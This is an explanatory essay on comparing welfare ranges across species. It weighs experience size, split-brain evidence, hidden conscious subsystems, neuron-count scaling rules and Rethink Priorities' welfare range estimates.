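Differences in field size could, in principle, make welfare ranges very different between species. Suppose a chicken and a human can both feel anything from −100 to +100 at each point, but the human's field is 20 times as large. If every part of the field could reach these extremes at once, the chicken's welfare range would be 200 and the human's 4,000. Rethink Priorities based its suggestion that chickens and humans might have the same welfare range on what intense feelings do for an animal. Even if that reasoning is right about intensity, humans could still have a much wider range if size also matters.

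Size might also help explain why depression can be worse than a sharp pain in a finger. The pain may be more intense, but depression can affect almost everything a person is aware of. A fruit fly could then have something like depression without suffering nearly as much as a depressed person, because its experience would contain less for the depression to affect.

### The split brain

The clearest test case for experience size comes from an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, the patients seem much the same in everyday life. But if an experimenter flashes the word TAXABLE so that one hemisphere sees only TAX and the other only ABLE, the patient may say "tax" while the left hand writes "able". Many people conclude that these patients have two streams of experience, each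 covering about half of the body and half of the visual field.

Suppose such a patient puts both arms in an ice bath. If only intensity matters, and each hemisphere can feel almost as intensely as the whole brain did, each stream might suffer 0.99 times as much as the person would have before the operation. The total would then be 1.98 times as much, so the operation would have almost doubled the harm from the bath. If size matters, each stream feels the cold in only one arm, and the total is about the same as before.

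Supporters of experience size find it suspicious that a cut could create so much extra suffering. But the size view implies that total suffering stays about the same only if each hemisphere has about half of the original field. Some critics think the right hemisphere has much less capacity for welfare than the left. If so, the total after the operation would be clearly lower than before on the size view, and well below 1.98 if only intensity matters.

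After split-brain surgery, each hemisphere has a different half of the original experience, whereas each half of Bostrom's computer, once insulation separates them, still runs the whole program and so experiences a complete visual field and a complete body. Two experiences of the original size would contain twice as much feeling, so experience size gives no reason to think that the total stays the same in Bostrom's case. It also gives no reason to think that thick wires add feeling, so someone can accept experience size and still agree with Bostrom about redundant hardware.

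### Objections to experience size

Two aching arms would be worse than one even if feelings were averaged across the field, so the example does not show that they add up. Suppose a person's field has ten equal parts, and one part hurts at −4 while the rest feel neutral. The average is −0.4, and a second ache at −4 lowers it to −0.8. But if the whole body hurts at −4, the average is −4 however large the body is, so if feelings are averaged, size would make no difference to how bad the ice bath feels.

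Averaging has the awkward consequence that losing a neutral part of the field can make an experience worse. For the person with one ache, the same ache would be spread over nine parts instead of ten, and the average would fall from −0.4 to −0.44. On this measure, losing the feeling in a painless arm would make a toothache worse, and opening a second eye on a grey wall would ease it. Adding up the parts avoids this.

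Another possibility is that the brain combines everything into one overall feeling. In Tomasik's example on Reducing Suffering, signals of 3, 1, −4 and 2 might combine into a single conscious feeling of 2. If pleasure and pain work this way, the size of the field affects what goes into the total, but the total need not grow with it. A brain with a large body to look after might give less weight to each part. People talk about separate pains in separate places, which suggests that they are conscious of more than the total. But they also talk about feeling good or bad overall, and it is unclear which matters more for welfare.

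Shriver's distinction between the richness of an experience and its pleasantness creates a more serious problem. He imagines two people who get the same joy from eating blueberries, although one notices far more of the subtle variations in taste and texture. That person's experience is richer, but under hedonism it is no better, because the pleasure is the same. Shriver points out that researchers can separate the sensory side of pain from its unpleasantness in experiments. A larger sensory field might therefore add more to perceive without adding more pleasure or pain. Size widens the welfare range only if the extra parts of the field can feel good or bad.

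Even then, the welfare range might not grow in proportion to size. Mild aches in both arms seem to hurt independently, but a severe pain in one arm can make it hard to notice anything else. If extreme pain takes up most of a person's attention wherever it is, the worst possible experience might not be much worse for someone with a large field. Size would then matter most for moderate feelings, but the welfare range depends on the most extreme ones.

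The size of an experience is also hard to compare between species. It makes sense to say that someone sees more with two eyes than with one, but it is less clear how to compare a human's visual field with a dog's sense of smell or whatever a bat experiences through sonar. Adding up the parts requires a unit of size that applies to all of them, and nobody has proposed one.

### Does consciousness come in degrees?

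Experience size is one of several ways in which one creature might be more conscious than another, but some researchers doubt that such comparisons make sense. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen have argued against ranking conscious states on a single scale. They think drowsiness, dreaming and light sedation change consciousness along several dimensions, such as what a person can be aware of and how well they can use the information. A dreamer may have vivid experiences and little control over her thoughts, so she is not simply more or less conscious than someone who is awake but dazed.

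The philosopher Andrew Lee defends the idea that consciousness comes in degrees, though he thinks whether it does depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. One theory he discusses, atomism, says that a person's total experience consists of many small, indivisible experiences. An atomist might naturally say that a creature with more of these is more conscious. Experience size is a similar idea but does not require indivisible parts, just as one field can be larger than another without being made of tiles.

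The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* asks whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, a half-asleep patient might have a toothache as intense as a fully awake patient's and still suffer less from it. It is hard to tell whether this is possible or whether the half-asleep patient's pain would just be less intense.

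Bostrom warns that infants, simpler animals and people falling asleep are poor examples of a change in quantity alone, because their experiences also differ in kind and are more fragmented or diffuse. His fractional minds would have exactly the same experience as a whole mind, only less of it.

According to Tomasik's page, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield compares consciousness to a dimmer switch. In her model, groups of neurons spread activity through the brain, and a larger group means more consciousness. Anaesthesia and sleep make the groups smaller, but so do sexual arousal and some drugs, which can produce very intense emotions. If she is right, a being can have less consciousness in her sense while feeling more intensely, so that amount cannot be used to measure a welfare range.

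Few of the main theories of consciousness include a quantity that neuron counts could estimate. Integrated information theory gives each system a number for how conscious it is, but that number depends on how the system's parts affect one another, so adding neurons doesn't necessarily raise it. For global workspace theory, the quantity could be how much information the brain broadcasts. But Tomasik points out that the theory also describes groups of neurons competing for influence, and a group's influence depends on how strong its competitors in the same brain are. A small winning group in a small brain might therefore count as much as a large one in a large brain.

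Victor Lamme's theory links consciousness to signals that loop back through a network. Small and large loops would both qualify, and the theory doesn't determine whether a large one should count for more. Shriver concludes that most leading theories don't address how consciousness relates to the number of neurons.

### Can one neuron carry pain?

Shriver considers the possibility that each neuron has a little consciousness and moral weight of its own. Some versions of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, would imply this. Someone who thought the idea had a one-in-ten chance of being true might still see it as a reason to give large brains more weight.

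Shriver objects that a neuron is not inherently tied to pain or pleasure. A neuron that passes on signals from an injury receives inputs and either fires or doesn't. A surgeon could in principle move it to a circuit for pleasure or for something neutral, and it would work the same way. Some neurons probably take part in both pain and pleasure. A neuron considered alone is therefore no more likely to add something bad than something good, and Shriver concludes that adding one should not change the expected value of the system. The same applies to any larger circuit that could be moved in this way.

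This is a good objection to the claim that a single neuron suffers, but it is less effective against using neuron counts to estimate a welfare range. Suppose a brain's welfare is equally likely to be −10 or +10, and extra neurons change these values to −20 and +20. The expected value is still zero, but the range doubles from 20 to 40. An extra loudspeaker makes both sad and happy music louder, and neurons might similarly add to the strength or amount of whatever the whole brain is feeling.

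Shriver treats this as a separate proposal and argues against it with his example of five relay neurons that enlarge a network without changing what it does. If each neuron adds to the capacity for feeling, the enlarged network has 62.5 per cent more capacity. Shriver finds this implausible because nothing the network does would reveal the difference, which makes the proposal essentially untestable.

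Almond could accept that result, since he thinks redundant hardware adds value. Bostrom would reject it for the same reason he rejects the doubled logic gates. But the relay neurons lengthen the path through the network, while joining two brains puts matching circuits side by side. Someone could therefore think that parallel copies add feeling without thinking that a longer chain does.

Being untestable also counts less against the idea of quantity of experience than it would against most scientific claims. If quantity of experience is real, some facts about it may be impossible to check. Bostrom's fractional minds, for example, would not notice that they were fractional, and no behaviour could reveal it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use neuron counts as a proxy, because they could not find out whether the proxy worked.

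The usual reply is that real brains prune idle neurons, so more neurons in an adult animal should mean more processing. Shriver accepts that this gives the proxy some support, but notes that different circuits can turn the same inputs into the same outputs with different numbers of neurons, even when none are idle.

### Are large brains like small ones joined together?

The fourth step of the argument works only if real large brains resemble smaller brains joined together, and they do so only partly. Chittka and Niven, whom Reducing Suffering quotes, say that larger brains have larger neurons and more repeats of the same circuits. The repetition makes perception more precise and detailed and lets the brain do more work in parallel. But large brains also have specialized regions, so a human brain is not several hundred chicken brains working side by side.

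Tomasik uses two short programs to illustrate what the repetition might do. The simple one has a single temperature sensor, which reads 10 degrees above a threshold, and calculates suffering directly from that reading. The complex one has three sensors, which read 8, 11 and 7. It takes a weighted average of about 9, passes the result through several noisy stages and combines it with other information to produce one value for suffering. The complex program has much more machinery for detecting heat, but most of the extra machinery makes the reading more reliable. It isn't clear that any of those steps should count as additional suffering.

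Robert Wiblin offers a weaker argument that doesn't require comparing large brains with joined ones. He asks us to imagine a Mouse and a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the Mouse can and more, so perhaps the extra machinery should be given some weight. Under hedonism, it matters only if it adds pleasant or unpleasant experience. If Mouse+ can feel everything the Mouse can and can also feel lonely while in pain, its worst moment may be worse than the Mouse's. If the extra machinery only helps Mouse+ navigate a maze, its welfare range is the same as the Mouse's. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how much wider the range would be.

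Experience size is the version that best withstands Shriver's objections. It does not require individual neurons to suffer, and on this view relay neurons add nothing to what an animal can feel at once. People can also check some of its claims in themselves, for example by reporting whether two aches are worse than one. But it gives only limited support to counting all the neurons in a brain, because it depends on how much of an animal's experience can feel good or bad at once, and most neurons may have little to do with that. The many neurons in an elephant's cerebellum might help it control its trunk without enlarging its experience, while a much smaller number that let it feel pain along the whole trunk might enlarge its experience considerably.

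## Could a large brain contain many conscious subjects?

A larger brain might contain more subjects, rather than one subject that feels more. According to the conscious subsystems hypothesis, some parts of a brain have experiences of their own, which the person never feels or reports. If larger brains have more of these parts, the total welfare in a brain grows with its size, even if no single subject feels more.

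*Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a Rethink Priorities study by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, shows how much the number of subjects in a brain could affect comparisons of pain between species. If there is one subject for every 220 million neurons, a chicken has one and a human has about 400. If all 400 are in pain whenever the person reports pain, the human's injury involves about 400 times as much pain as a similar injury to the chicken.

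They reconstruct the argument for the hypothesis as follows:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated on their own.
2. A part that would be conscious on its own is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

Even if a large brain does contain many conscious subjects, the hidden ones might not affect welfare. Under hedonism, they matter only if some of their experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. Anyone who wants to help them also needs to know whether their welfare rises and falls with the person's. If a hidden subject is as likely to benefit from the person's injury as to suffer from it, the effects on it cancel out in expectation.

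### Would a part of a brain be conscious on its own?

Carl Shulman supports the first premise by comparing parts of human brains with insects. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and he thinks a human brain contains many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain. Someone who thinks insects might be conscious should therefore take seriously the possibility that these subsystems are conscious too.

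Michael St. Jules, who co-wrote the study, had earlier argued that several leading theories of consciousness suggest that parts of a brain could be conscious too. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to broadcasting information across the whole brain, but a part of the brain can also broadcast information among its own parts. Unless reaching the whole brain is special in some way, this local broadcasting should also produce consciousness.

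Fischer and colleagues object that the evidence for these theories comes from self-report. Researchers ask people what they experienced and look for brain processes that correlate with the answers. If people reported seeing a picture only when signals looped back through the visual system, this would show that the loops accompany reports of seeing in humans, not that everything with a loop is conscious. An electron influences other particles, which influence it in return, but that is no evidence that electrons have experiences. The claim that consciousness consists of looping signals goes well beyond the experiments.

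A defender of hidden subjects can reply that self-report reveals only the system that does the reporting. A subsystem that can't control speech or movement would stay silent whether or not it felt anything. This is a fair reply to the claim that silence is evidence against hidden subjects, but it provides no evidence that they exist.

Functionalism doesn't help much either. A human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but for a functionalist this doesn't imply that it contains hundreds of thousands of fly-sized minds. That depends on what the neurons do, which can differ greatly between two groups of the same size. A fly uses its brain to find food, avoid danger and control its body, while a patch of human cortex with as many neurons might only detect edges for other regions to use.

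Fischer and colleagues also think that some functions needed for valence, such as selective attention, probably don't occur thousands of times in one brain. The extra neurons in a human brain are more likely to sharpen perception or combine more kinds of information. Social pain poses a particular problem for the hypothesis, because feeling rejected requires understanding a social situation, which few subsystems could do. If physical pain occurred in thousands of subsystems and the pain of rejection in only one, a stubbed toe could involve more suffering than the loss of a friend. Fischer and colleagues find this counterintuitive but accept that it may follow from the hypothesis.

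### Do split-brain patients have two minds?

The brain's two hemispheres are much better candidates. Luke Roelofs, commenting on the study, pointed out that no theory is needed to show that they satisfy the first premise, since a person can live with only one hemisphere. Split-brain patients are therefore the main evidence on whether one skull can contain two subjects.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients in Germany after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either the same hand or the other. One patient, TJ, was right in all 26 trials that used one hand but in only 4 of the 30 that used both, which is no better than guessing.

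When the experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing. Yet she could locate touches on that hand if she answered with it. In another test, she couldn't arrange coloured cubes into a simple square with her right hand and said something was wrong with her eyesight. Her left hand then completed most of the patterns quickly. This looks like the behaviour of two subjects, one of whom can't speak. However, the researchers gave her only one object and two right-handed puzzles before stopping to spare her frustration.

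An earlier study suggested that the surgery has less effect on the unity of the mind. In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of their visual field. But the patients could tell when an object was present anywhere in the field, and could say where and what it was at well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were confident. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

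Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think signals between the hemispheres could explain these results. The hemisphere that sees an object might cause a slight movement of the eyes or face, which the other could learn to use as a cue. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) lists two other explanations: information may cross through structures below the cortex, and each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The review brought together researchers from both sides of the dispute, who agreed that there was not enough evidence to show whether these patients have one mind or two.

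One experiment they describe shows why behaviour is hard to interpret. Researchers showed a digit to a patient called Joe on the left side of his visual field, so the information went to his right hemisphere. Joe guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower guess, until he got the right answer. This could be a conversation between two subjects, or one subject may have known the answer and needed help finding the word.

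The review suggests asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to express the choice by imagining a particular activity. A scanner could detect the imagined activity in each hemisphere separately. If two subjects chose independently and had no favourites, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two subjects with the same past might like the same option.

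The dispute was still unresolved in March 2026, when both sides spoke at *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium on split brains. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients had taken a computerised, eye-tracked version of Pinto's test and shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan maintained that the surgery doesn't necessarily create two conscious agents. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between patients. Bekir and colleagues tested theirs 6 to 34 months after complete surgery, while many patients in the older research had years to learn to compensate.

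But even if the surgery creates two minds, there may have been only one before it. At the symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch explained that, according to integrated information theory, the connected brain has a single mind, which splits into two once the surgeon cuts enough fibres. Someone who accepts this can agree that each hemisphere would be conscious on its own and still reject the second premise of the argument for hidden subjects.

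A fourth German patient, BT, kept about one centimetre of his corpus callosum and showed no disconnection on any test. He correctly located all ten touches across his two hands. If such a small connection can unite the hemispheres, parts of an ordinary brain that share far more connections are unlikely to be separate subjects. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because two subjects who exchanged information efficiently could pass the same tests.

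Joe Gottlieb, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, gives a probability of up to 0.1 that there are multiple subjects in split-brain cases. He notes that the main philosophical argument for two subjects assumes that a person can feel experiences together only if they can report or use them together, an assumption other philosophers dispute. Two subjects per person would be far fewer than the 400 in the calculation above. If chickens had two as well, the ratio between the species wouldn't change. It could shift in the chicken's favour, since birds' brains naturally resemble split brains in some ways.

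An octopus probably contains only one subject, though it might seem an even better candidate for several because its arms can do a lot without the brain. An amputated arm still pulls away from a pinprick, but such reflexes can occur without feeling, and in an intact octopus it is the central brain that processes information about injuries. Gottlieb gives a probability of at most 0.025 that an octopus ordinarily has nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm, which raises the expected number from 1 to at most 1.2.

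### Can a conscious being contain other conscious beings?

The second premise is easier to accept if minds can contain other minds. In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined giving each of China's billion people a two-way radio and a simple rule for responding to signals. Together they would control an artificial body and reproduce the workings of a human brain for an hour. Functionalism seems to imply that this system would have a mind just like yours. The people would still be conscious, so one conscious being would contain a billion others.

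Block thought this was a reason to reject functionalism. On Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers how much such a mind would matter. He is tempted to say that if it does the same things as one human brain, it matters as much as one human, whatever it is made of. On this view, its welfare would be separate from that of the people inside it, so the total would be about a billion and one people's worth, mostly because of the number of people rather than the size of the mind they formed.

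The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies similar reasoning to a real country in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014). He argues that materialists, who hold that everything, including the mind, is physical, should accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much like us would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. If beings with such unfamiliar bodies can be conscious, he argues, it is hard to exclude the United States, which processes information, pursues goals, monitors itself and reports on its own condition. When he announced a draft in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference or become more sceptical of this kind of philosophy.

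We could avoid his conclusion by adopting an anti-nesting principle, which says that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. The United States then wouldn't be conscious, because Americans are. The principle would also rule out hidden subjects in a human brain, because we already know that the person is conscious.

A strict version of the principle has the strange consequence that you would stop being conscious if a tiny conscious creature replaced one of your neurons and did its job perfectly, even though you would talk and act exactly as before. François Kammerer, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a narrower version that applies only when the conscious parts have a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that it isn't clear that this version excludes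 existing groups of people.

If minds can be nested, they are also harder to count. The figure of 400 subjects in a human brain comes from dividing its neurons into groups that don't overlap, but Roelofs sees no good reason to rule out overlap. If a brain had 20 separable parts, they could be combined in over a million ways. Most of these combinations would probably not be conscious, but if even a small share were, the number of subjects might not be proportional to the number of neurons.

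### Should a small chance of hidden subjects change priorities?

Fischer and colleagues assign very low credences to the claims behind the hypothesis, although they don't give a single figure. Even a low credence could matter if the number of possible subjects is large enough. With a credence of 0.2 in each of the two premises, and one subject in the brain if either is false, the expected number in a human is

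0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

If subjects might need only 10,000 neurons, the numbers are much larger. The table shows the study's examples, which are not meant as best estimates. The last two include a third credence, of the same size, that groups of 10,000 neurons are conscious.

| Credence in each claim | Neurons per subject | Expected subjects in a human | Expected subjects in the other animal |
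|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (two claims) | 220 million | 17 | 1 (chicken) |
| 0.05 (three claims) | 10,000 | 1,076 | 1 (insect with 10,000 neurons) |
| 0.2 (three claims) | 10,000 | 68,801 | 177 (chicken) |

Fischer and colleagues give three reasons not to move money from animals to people on this basis. The first is that chickens would have hidden subjects too, so the ratio never rises much above 390. If chicken welfare counts as much as human welfare, published estimates suggest that campaigns to improve conditions for hens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if the true figure is ten times lower, it is still 500, which is more than 390. The margin is narrow, though, and Fischer and colleagues haven't checked the 5,000 estimate.

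They also point out that anyone who thinks small groups of neurons are conscious should be more willing to think small animals are conscious. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. The hypothesis might therefore be a better reason to spend money on insects than on people.

Their third reason is that these credences could easily change. No available experiment can test the hypothesis, and someone could equally propose that small brains have the most intense feelings because they are less able to moderate them. A donor who followed every new argument would keep switching between opposite policies. Fischer and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much money depends on the hypothesis, or treating different types of brain neutrally until there is better evidence.

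### How many subjects would a punch hurt?

Even if hidden subjects exist, an injury to the person may affect only some of them. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines a human brain of 100 billion neurons as a million "insects" with 100,000 neurons each. At any moment, different parts are doing different things, and on average 100,000 of the insects are suffering. When someone punches the person in the face, that number rises to 200,000.

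The punch has added 100,000 suffering parts, which is a million to the power 5/6:

(10⁶)^(5/6) = 10⁵

Tomasik takes this to suggest that the harm from an injury grows more slowly than brain size. Lifetime suffering, however, grows in proportion to brain size. In ten ordinary minutes, a human brain contains 100,000 × 10 = 1 million "insect"-minutes of suffering, while a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute. The human brain has a million times as many parts as the insect's and a million times as much suffering.

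The exponent of 5/6 comes entirely from invented numbers. If only 110,000 parts suffered after the punch, the increase would be 10,000 and the exponent would be 2/3. One example also can't show how the harm changes across brains of different sizes. If an injury always made an extra tenth of a brain's parts suffer, a brain with 1,000 parts would have 100 more suffering parts and the human brain would have 1,000 times as many, so the harm would grow in proportion to size. With an exponent of 5/6, the smaller brain would have about 316 more suffering parts, and the human brain only about 316 times as many. Tomasik warns against taking the example too seriously. He cares more about a real insect than about an insect-sized part of a human brain, because the insect is more independent.

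In this example, the suffering in a skull also differs from the suffering of the person. If there were a million hidden subjects, their combined feelings would be greater than the person's unless each felt about a million times less intensely than she does. Fischer and colleagues see no reason to expect such a large difference, so most of the welfare in the skull would probably belong to the hidden subjects, who never speak.

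But these subjects would be a population, like the residents of a city, and a welfare range belongs to an individual. A city can contain far more suffering than a village even if no resident can suffer more than a villager can. Similarly, a larger brain could contain more hidden subjects without widening the person's own range, and none of those subjects would need to feel more than a small animal does.

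## How should a neuron count be turned into a welfare range when theories disagree?

A human has about 391 times as many neurons as a chicken. The scaling rule, the function that converts a neuron count into a welfare range, determines whether a human can feel 391 times as much, slightly more, or no more at all. The arguments about intensity, experience size and hidden subjects support different rules, and none is strong enough to exclude the other rules. Someone who has to choose between helping hens and helping people can pick one rule or average over several. But the result of averaging can depend on whether the human's or the chicken's welfare range is used as the unit.

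### The rules

In the table, *n* is an animal's neuron count, *N* is the human count of 86 billion, and *R* is the animal's welfare range as a fraction of a human's. The last two columns give a human's welfare range divided by a chicken's and by that of an insect with 100,000 neurons, respectively.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Human ÷ chicken | Human ÷ insect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | *R* = 1 | Among conscious animals, neuron number makes no difference | 1 | 1 |
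| Threshold | *R* = 1 if *n* ≥ *T*, otherwise 0 | A brain needs *T* neurons, and extra ones add nothing | 1 if *T* is at most 220 million | 1 if *T* is at most 100,000 |
| Logarithm | *R* = log *n* / log *N* | Each doubling adds the same fixed amount | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Power, *a* = 2/5 | *R* = (*n*/*N*)^(2/5) | Each doubling multiplies the range by 1.32 | 11 | 240 |
| Power, *a* = 1/2 (square root) | *R* = (*n*/*N*)^(1/2) | Each doubling multiplies the range by 1.41 | 20 | 930 |
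| Linear | *R* = *n*/*N* | Each neuron adds the same amount | 391 | 860,000 |
| Faster than linear (square) | *R* = (*n*/*N*)² | Each possible connection between neurons adds the same amount | 153,000 | 740 billion |

Equal welfare ranges fit the view that extra neurons only let an animal feel finer differences within the same range. The argument for a threshold is that even simple pain requires some neural processing. Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* suggests that an animal in pain needs some representation of its body, some way to register how strong the pain is, and some link to behaviour. But this may take few neurons. Bees have fewer than a million, yet they play and can recognise an object through one sense after learning it through another.

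The logarithmic rule is flawed because its result depends on the unit used to count neurons. Its human-to-chicken ratio of 1.3 comes from counting neurons one at a time. If one counts in millions, a human has 86,000 and a chicken 220, and the ratio of the logarithms is 2.1. If one counts in hundreds of millions, it is 8.6. In billions, the chicken has 0.22, whose logarithm is negative, so its welfare range would be negative too. Changing the unit subtracts the same constant from both logarithms, which changes their ratio. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to say at what brain size returns start to diminish, because otherwise the choice of unit sets that size without justification. The power rules do not have this problem, because the unit cancels out of *n*/*N*.

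Power rules need an exponent. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik notes that a human has about 10⁵ times as many neurons as a cockroach but feels that the human matters at most 10² times as much, which gives an exponent of 2/5. He offers this as a quick approximation, and it extends one intuition about cockroaches to every other animal. Among the other arguments, dividing the adjustment equally between two brains in one body gave 1/2, or 1/3 if the path from injury to reaction had three steps, and the example of the punched face gave 5/6. Exponents from 1/3 to 5/6 make a human's welfare range 7 to 145 times a chicken's.

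An exponent below 1 also implies that a divided brain can feel more in total than a whole one. With an exponent of 2/5, two half-brains together have about 1.5 times the capacity of the original. Some people would accept that, but the same formula gives 86 billion separate neurons a combined capacity 3.6 million times that of the brain they came from. A power rule therefore also needs a minimum neuron count, below which capacity is zero.

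Counting the hidden subjects in each brain gives a ratio close to the linear rule's, but it compares the total welfare in two brains, not the welfare ranges of two individuals.

As an example of a rule that rises faster than the neuron count, Tomasik mentions Metcalfe's law, which says that the value of a telephone network grows with the square of the number of users. A brain with twice as many neurons has four times as many possible connections. But a human neuron has only about 7,000 actual connections, and if that number stayed the same in a larger brain, the total would grow in proportion to the neurons. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik points out that under an exponential rule, a person with about 8,600 more neurons than everyone else (0.00001 per cent) would outweigh the rest of humanity. Neuron counts ordinarily vary between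 people by far more than that.

### Chickens, cows and insects

People often choose a rule with a few familiar animals in mind. In 2015, someone asked William MacAskill whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses. He chose the horses, saying his best guess was that animals should be weighted by the logarithm of their neural mass. He soon decided that this rule fitted poorly with his intuitions about insects.

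Carl Shulman used this exchange to show how much else a rule commits its user to. With round figures of 100,000 neurons for an insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow, the rules give these equivalents:

| | Linear | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects per chicken | 2,000 | 45 | 1.7 |
| Insects per cow | 30,000 | 173 | 1.9 |
| Chickens per cow | 15 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

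Shulman had heard several people propose a square root or a logarithm, mostly because they wanted cows to count for somewhat more than chickens. The bottom row shows that both rules do this, although the logarithm barely does. But there are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal. If the number is 200,000, the insects have as much total capacity for welfare as 100 chickens under the linear rule, about 4,500 under the square root and about 120,000 under the logarithm. Even if there is only a one-in-five chance that insects feel anything, their expected total is still 20, 900 and 24,000 times that of one chicken under the three rules.

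Most people who proposed these rules did not think that farming matters mainly because of its effects on wild insects, so they need to change either the rule or that opinion. The comparison doesn't show which they should change. It counts all the insects that exist rather than those a farm affects, and it doesn't show whether farming makes their lives better or worse. It still shows that a rule cannot be judged on cows and chickens alone, because a flatter rule that seems like a modest compromise between humans and chickens moves most of the total to the smallest animals.

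### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

The philosopher Bob Fischer led the best-known attempt to avoid relying on a single rule, a project at Rethink Priorities from 2021 to 2022. The organization's *Welfare Range Estimates* gives figures for 11 farmed species. It assumes hedonism and gives equal amounts of welfare equal weight.

The team started from the functions of pleasure and pain, which suggested looking at how complex an animal's representations of the world are, how complex its decisions are, and how rich its emotional life is. The team chose more than 100 proxies for these, such as parental care and reversal learning (the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else). They then searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species had each trait, and recorded a yes, a no, a leaning either way, or "unknown" if they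 found nothing relevant.

The team then used several models to turn these judgements into welfare ranges. Under the simplest kind of model, if a human had all of 50 traits and a chicken probably had 30, the chicken's range would be 0.6 of a human's. To allow for uncertainty, the team used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. If a chicken had a 70 per cent chance of having a trait, that trait would count in about 70 per cent of the runs.

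Rethink Priorities built more models than it used. It dropped one that gave every species the same range, because critics could say it was biased in favour of animals, and another that relied on quantitative measurements, because too much data was missing. It also left out a model based on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling an animal can detect, because it required assumptions beyond those of the project. Counting these differences measures how finely an animal distinguishes between feelings, so it gives a welfare range only if finer distinctions mean a wider range.

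The team then made two adjustments. The first was for speed, because some animals may have more experience per second than humans do. A possible sign of this is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, which is higher in some species. The team thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that such differences in speed exist and matter, and about a 40 per cent chance that flicker rates roughly track them, so it applied a partial correction. It then multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient. According to *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, that probability averaged 0.88 for chickens, 0.47 for bees and 0.45 for salmon.

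| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

These figures combine how intensely an animal can feel, how fast its experience may run and how likely the animal is to feel at all. A figure of 0.332 for chickens compares a chicken with a person at a single moment. Because it mixes these factors, and because people live much longer than chickens, it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

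Using the figures requires an estimate of how far a reform would move an animal within its range. In the team's illustration, a hen is halfway down the negative part of her range in a conventional cage and a quarter of the way down in a cage-free barn. Benefits are measured in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years), with one DALY equal here to the positive half of a human's range for a year. If ranges are symmetrical around neutral and the hen's is a tenth of a human's, the reform is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. It would be worth 0.083 with the median of 0.332, and 0.00064 with a linear neuron count.

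### How much difference neuron counts made

One of the models in the published mixture used neuron counts. A commenter understood that the mixture weighted eight models equally, which would give this one a weight of one eighth. Fischer's team doubted that neuron counts were a good guide, but included them partly because many people in its audience thought they were. In its post, the team called the weight "a kind of compromise with community credences", so it reflects what readers believed as well as the evidence.

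The team reported that including neuron counts changed the results only slightly. The use of medians helps explain this. If an eighth of the runs put chickens near zero, the median of all the runs is the 43rd percentile of the other seven-eighths, which is usually close to their own median. The neuron-count model has more effect at the bottom of the distribution. A linear count gives a chicken a welfare range of 0.0026, or 0.0022 after adjusting for the probability of sentience, which is very close to the published 5th percentile of 0.002. The low end of the chicken's interval therefore probably comes from the neuron-count model.

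Even a large error in the neuron count hardly mattered for fish. The team used 13 million neurons for salmon, which is probably far too low, but rerunning the model with 100 million raised the salmon's median by only 0.001.

### What critics say

Some of the rankings look odd, such as bees having a wider welfare range than salmon. Fischer finds this implausible, but the team left the result alone because it had no principled way to correct it and because the two intervals overlap. Bees may rank higher partly because scientists have studied them more. The method treated missing evidence as a reason to expect a larger difference from humans, so less-studied species scored lower.

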